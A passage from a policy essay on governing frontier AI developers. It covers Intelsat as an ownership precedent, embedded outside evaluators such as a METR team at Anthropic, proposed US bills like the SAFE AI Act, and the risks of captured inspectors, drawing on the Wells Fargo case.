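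Intelsat is a precedent for governments sharing ownership of a valuable technology. The United States and its partners founded it in 1964 to run communications satellites, and members had votes in proportion to their investment. The Soviet Union stayed out and later set up a competing network, Intersputnik. If an AI consortium formed without China, China could likewise set up a competing project, which would be much more dangerous than a competing satellite network.

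In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) favours a more modest approach in which the United States cooperates with China on AI safety but keeps its export controls. This would leave ownership and competition in place but be easier to negotiate. The White House has already taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside experts with the same access as employees can examine confidential evidence and tell the public what they conclude. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it was giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and will publish its risk assessments. The team has six members, and Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings before publishing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access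 to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund such evaluations and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in the industry's growth.

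Publishing a finding does not force a company to change. In November, an outside group said Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as the year before, despite Amodei's calls for a slowdown (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026).

Members of Congress want to give evaluators government backing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would rely on independent organisations to check models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use or release. It would also let officials limit how fast a developer's AI capabilities grow.

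The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would impose civil penalties and let states adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a similar plan, modelled on the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. It notes that the Pentagon already stations staff inside weapons contractors' factories.

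Inspectors who work inside a company can still miss or tolerate misconduct. Federal examiners worked inside Wells Fargo while its employees opened millions of accounts customers had not requested. Their agency's own 2017 review found that the agency had not properly followed up on 700 whistleblower complaints it learned of in 2010. AI evaluators would need technical skill, a way to report past their immediate superiors, and rules against moving straight into jobs at the companies they inspect. Officials could also misuse a power to block models, just as they could misuse a golden share, so developers would need a right of appeal.

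In a November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, including embedded evaluators. A month earlier, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make dangerous releases harder to prevent. The bills Anthropic lobbies for will be better evidence of its position than Amodei's essay.

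The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. The White House's AI task force has given leading developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. That deadline is much sooner, but a developer that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one.
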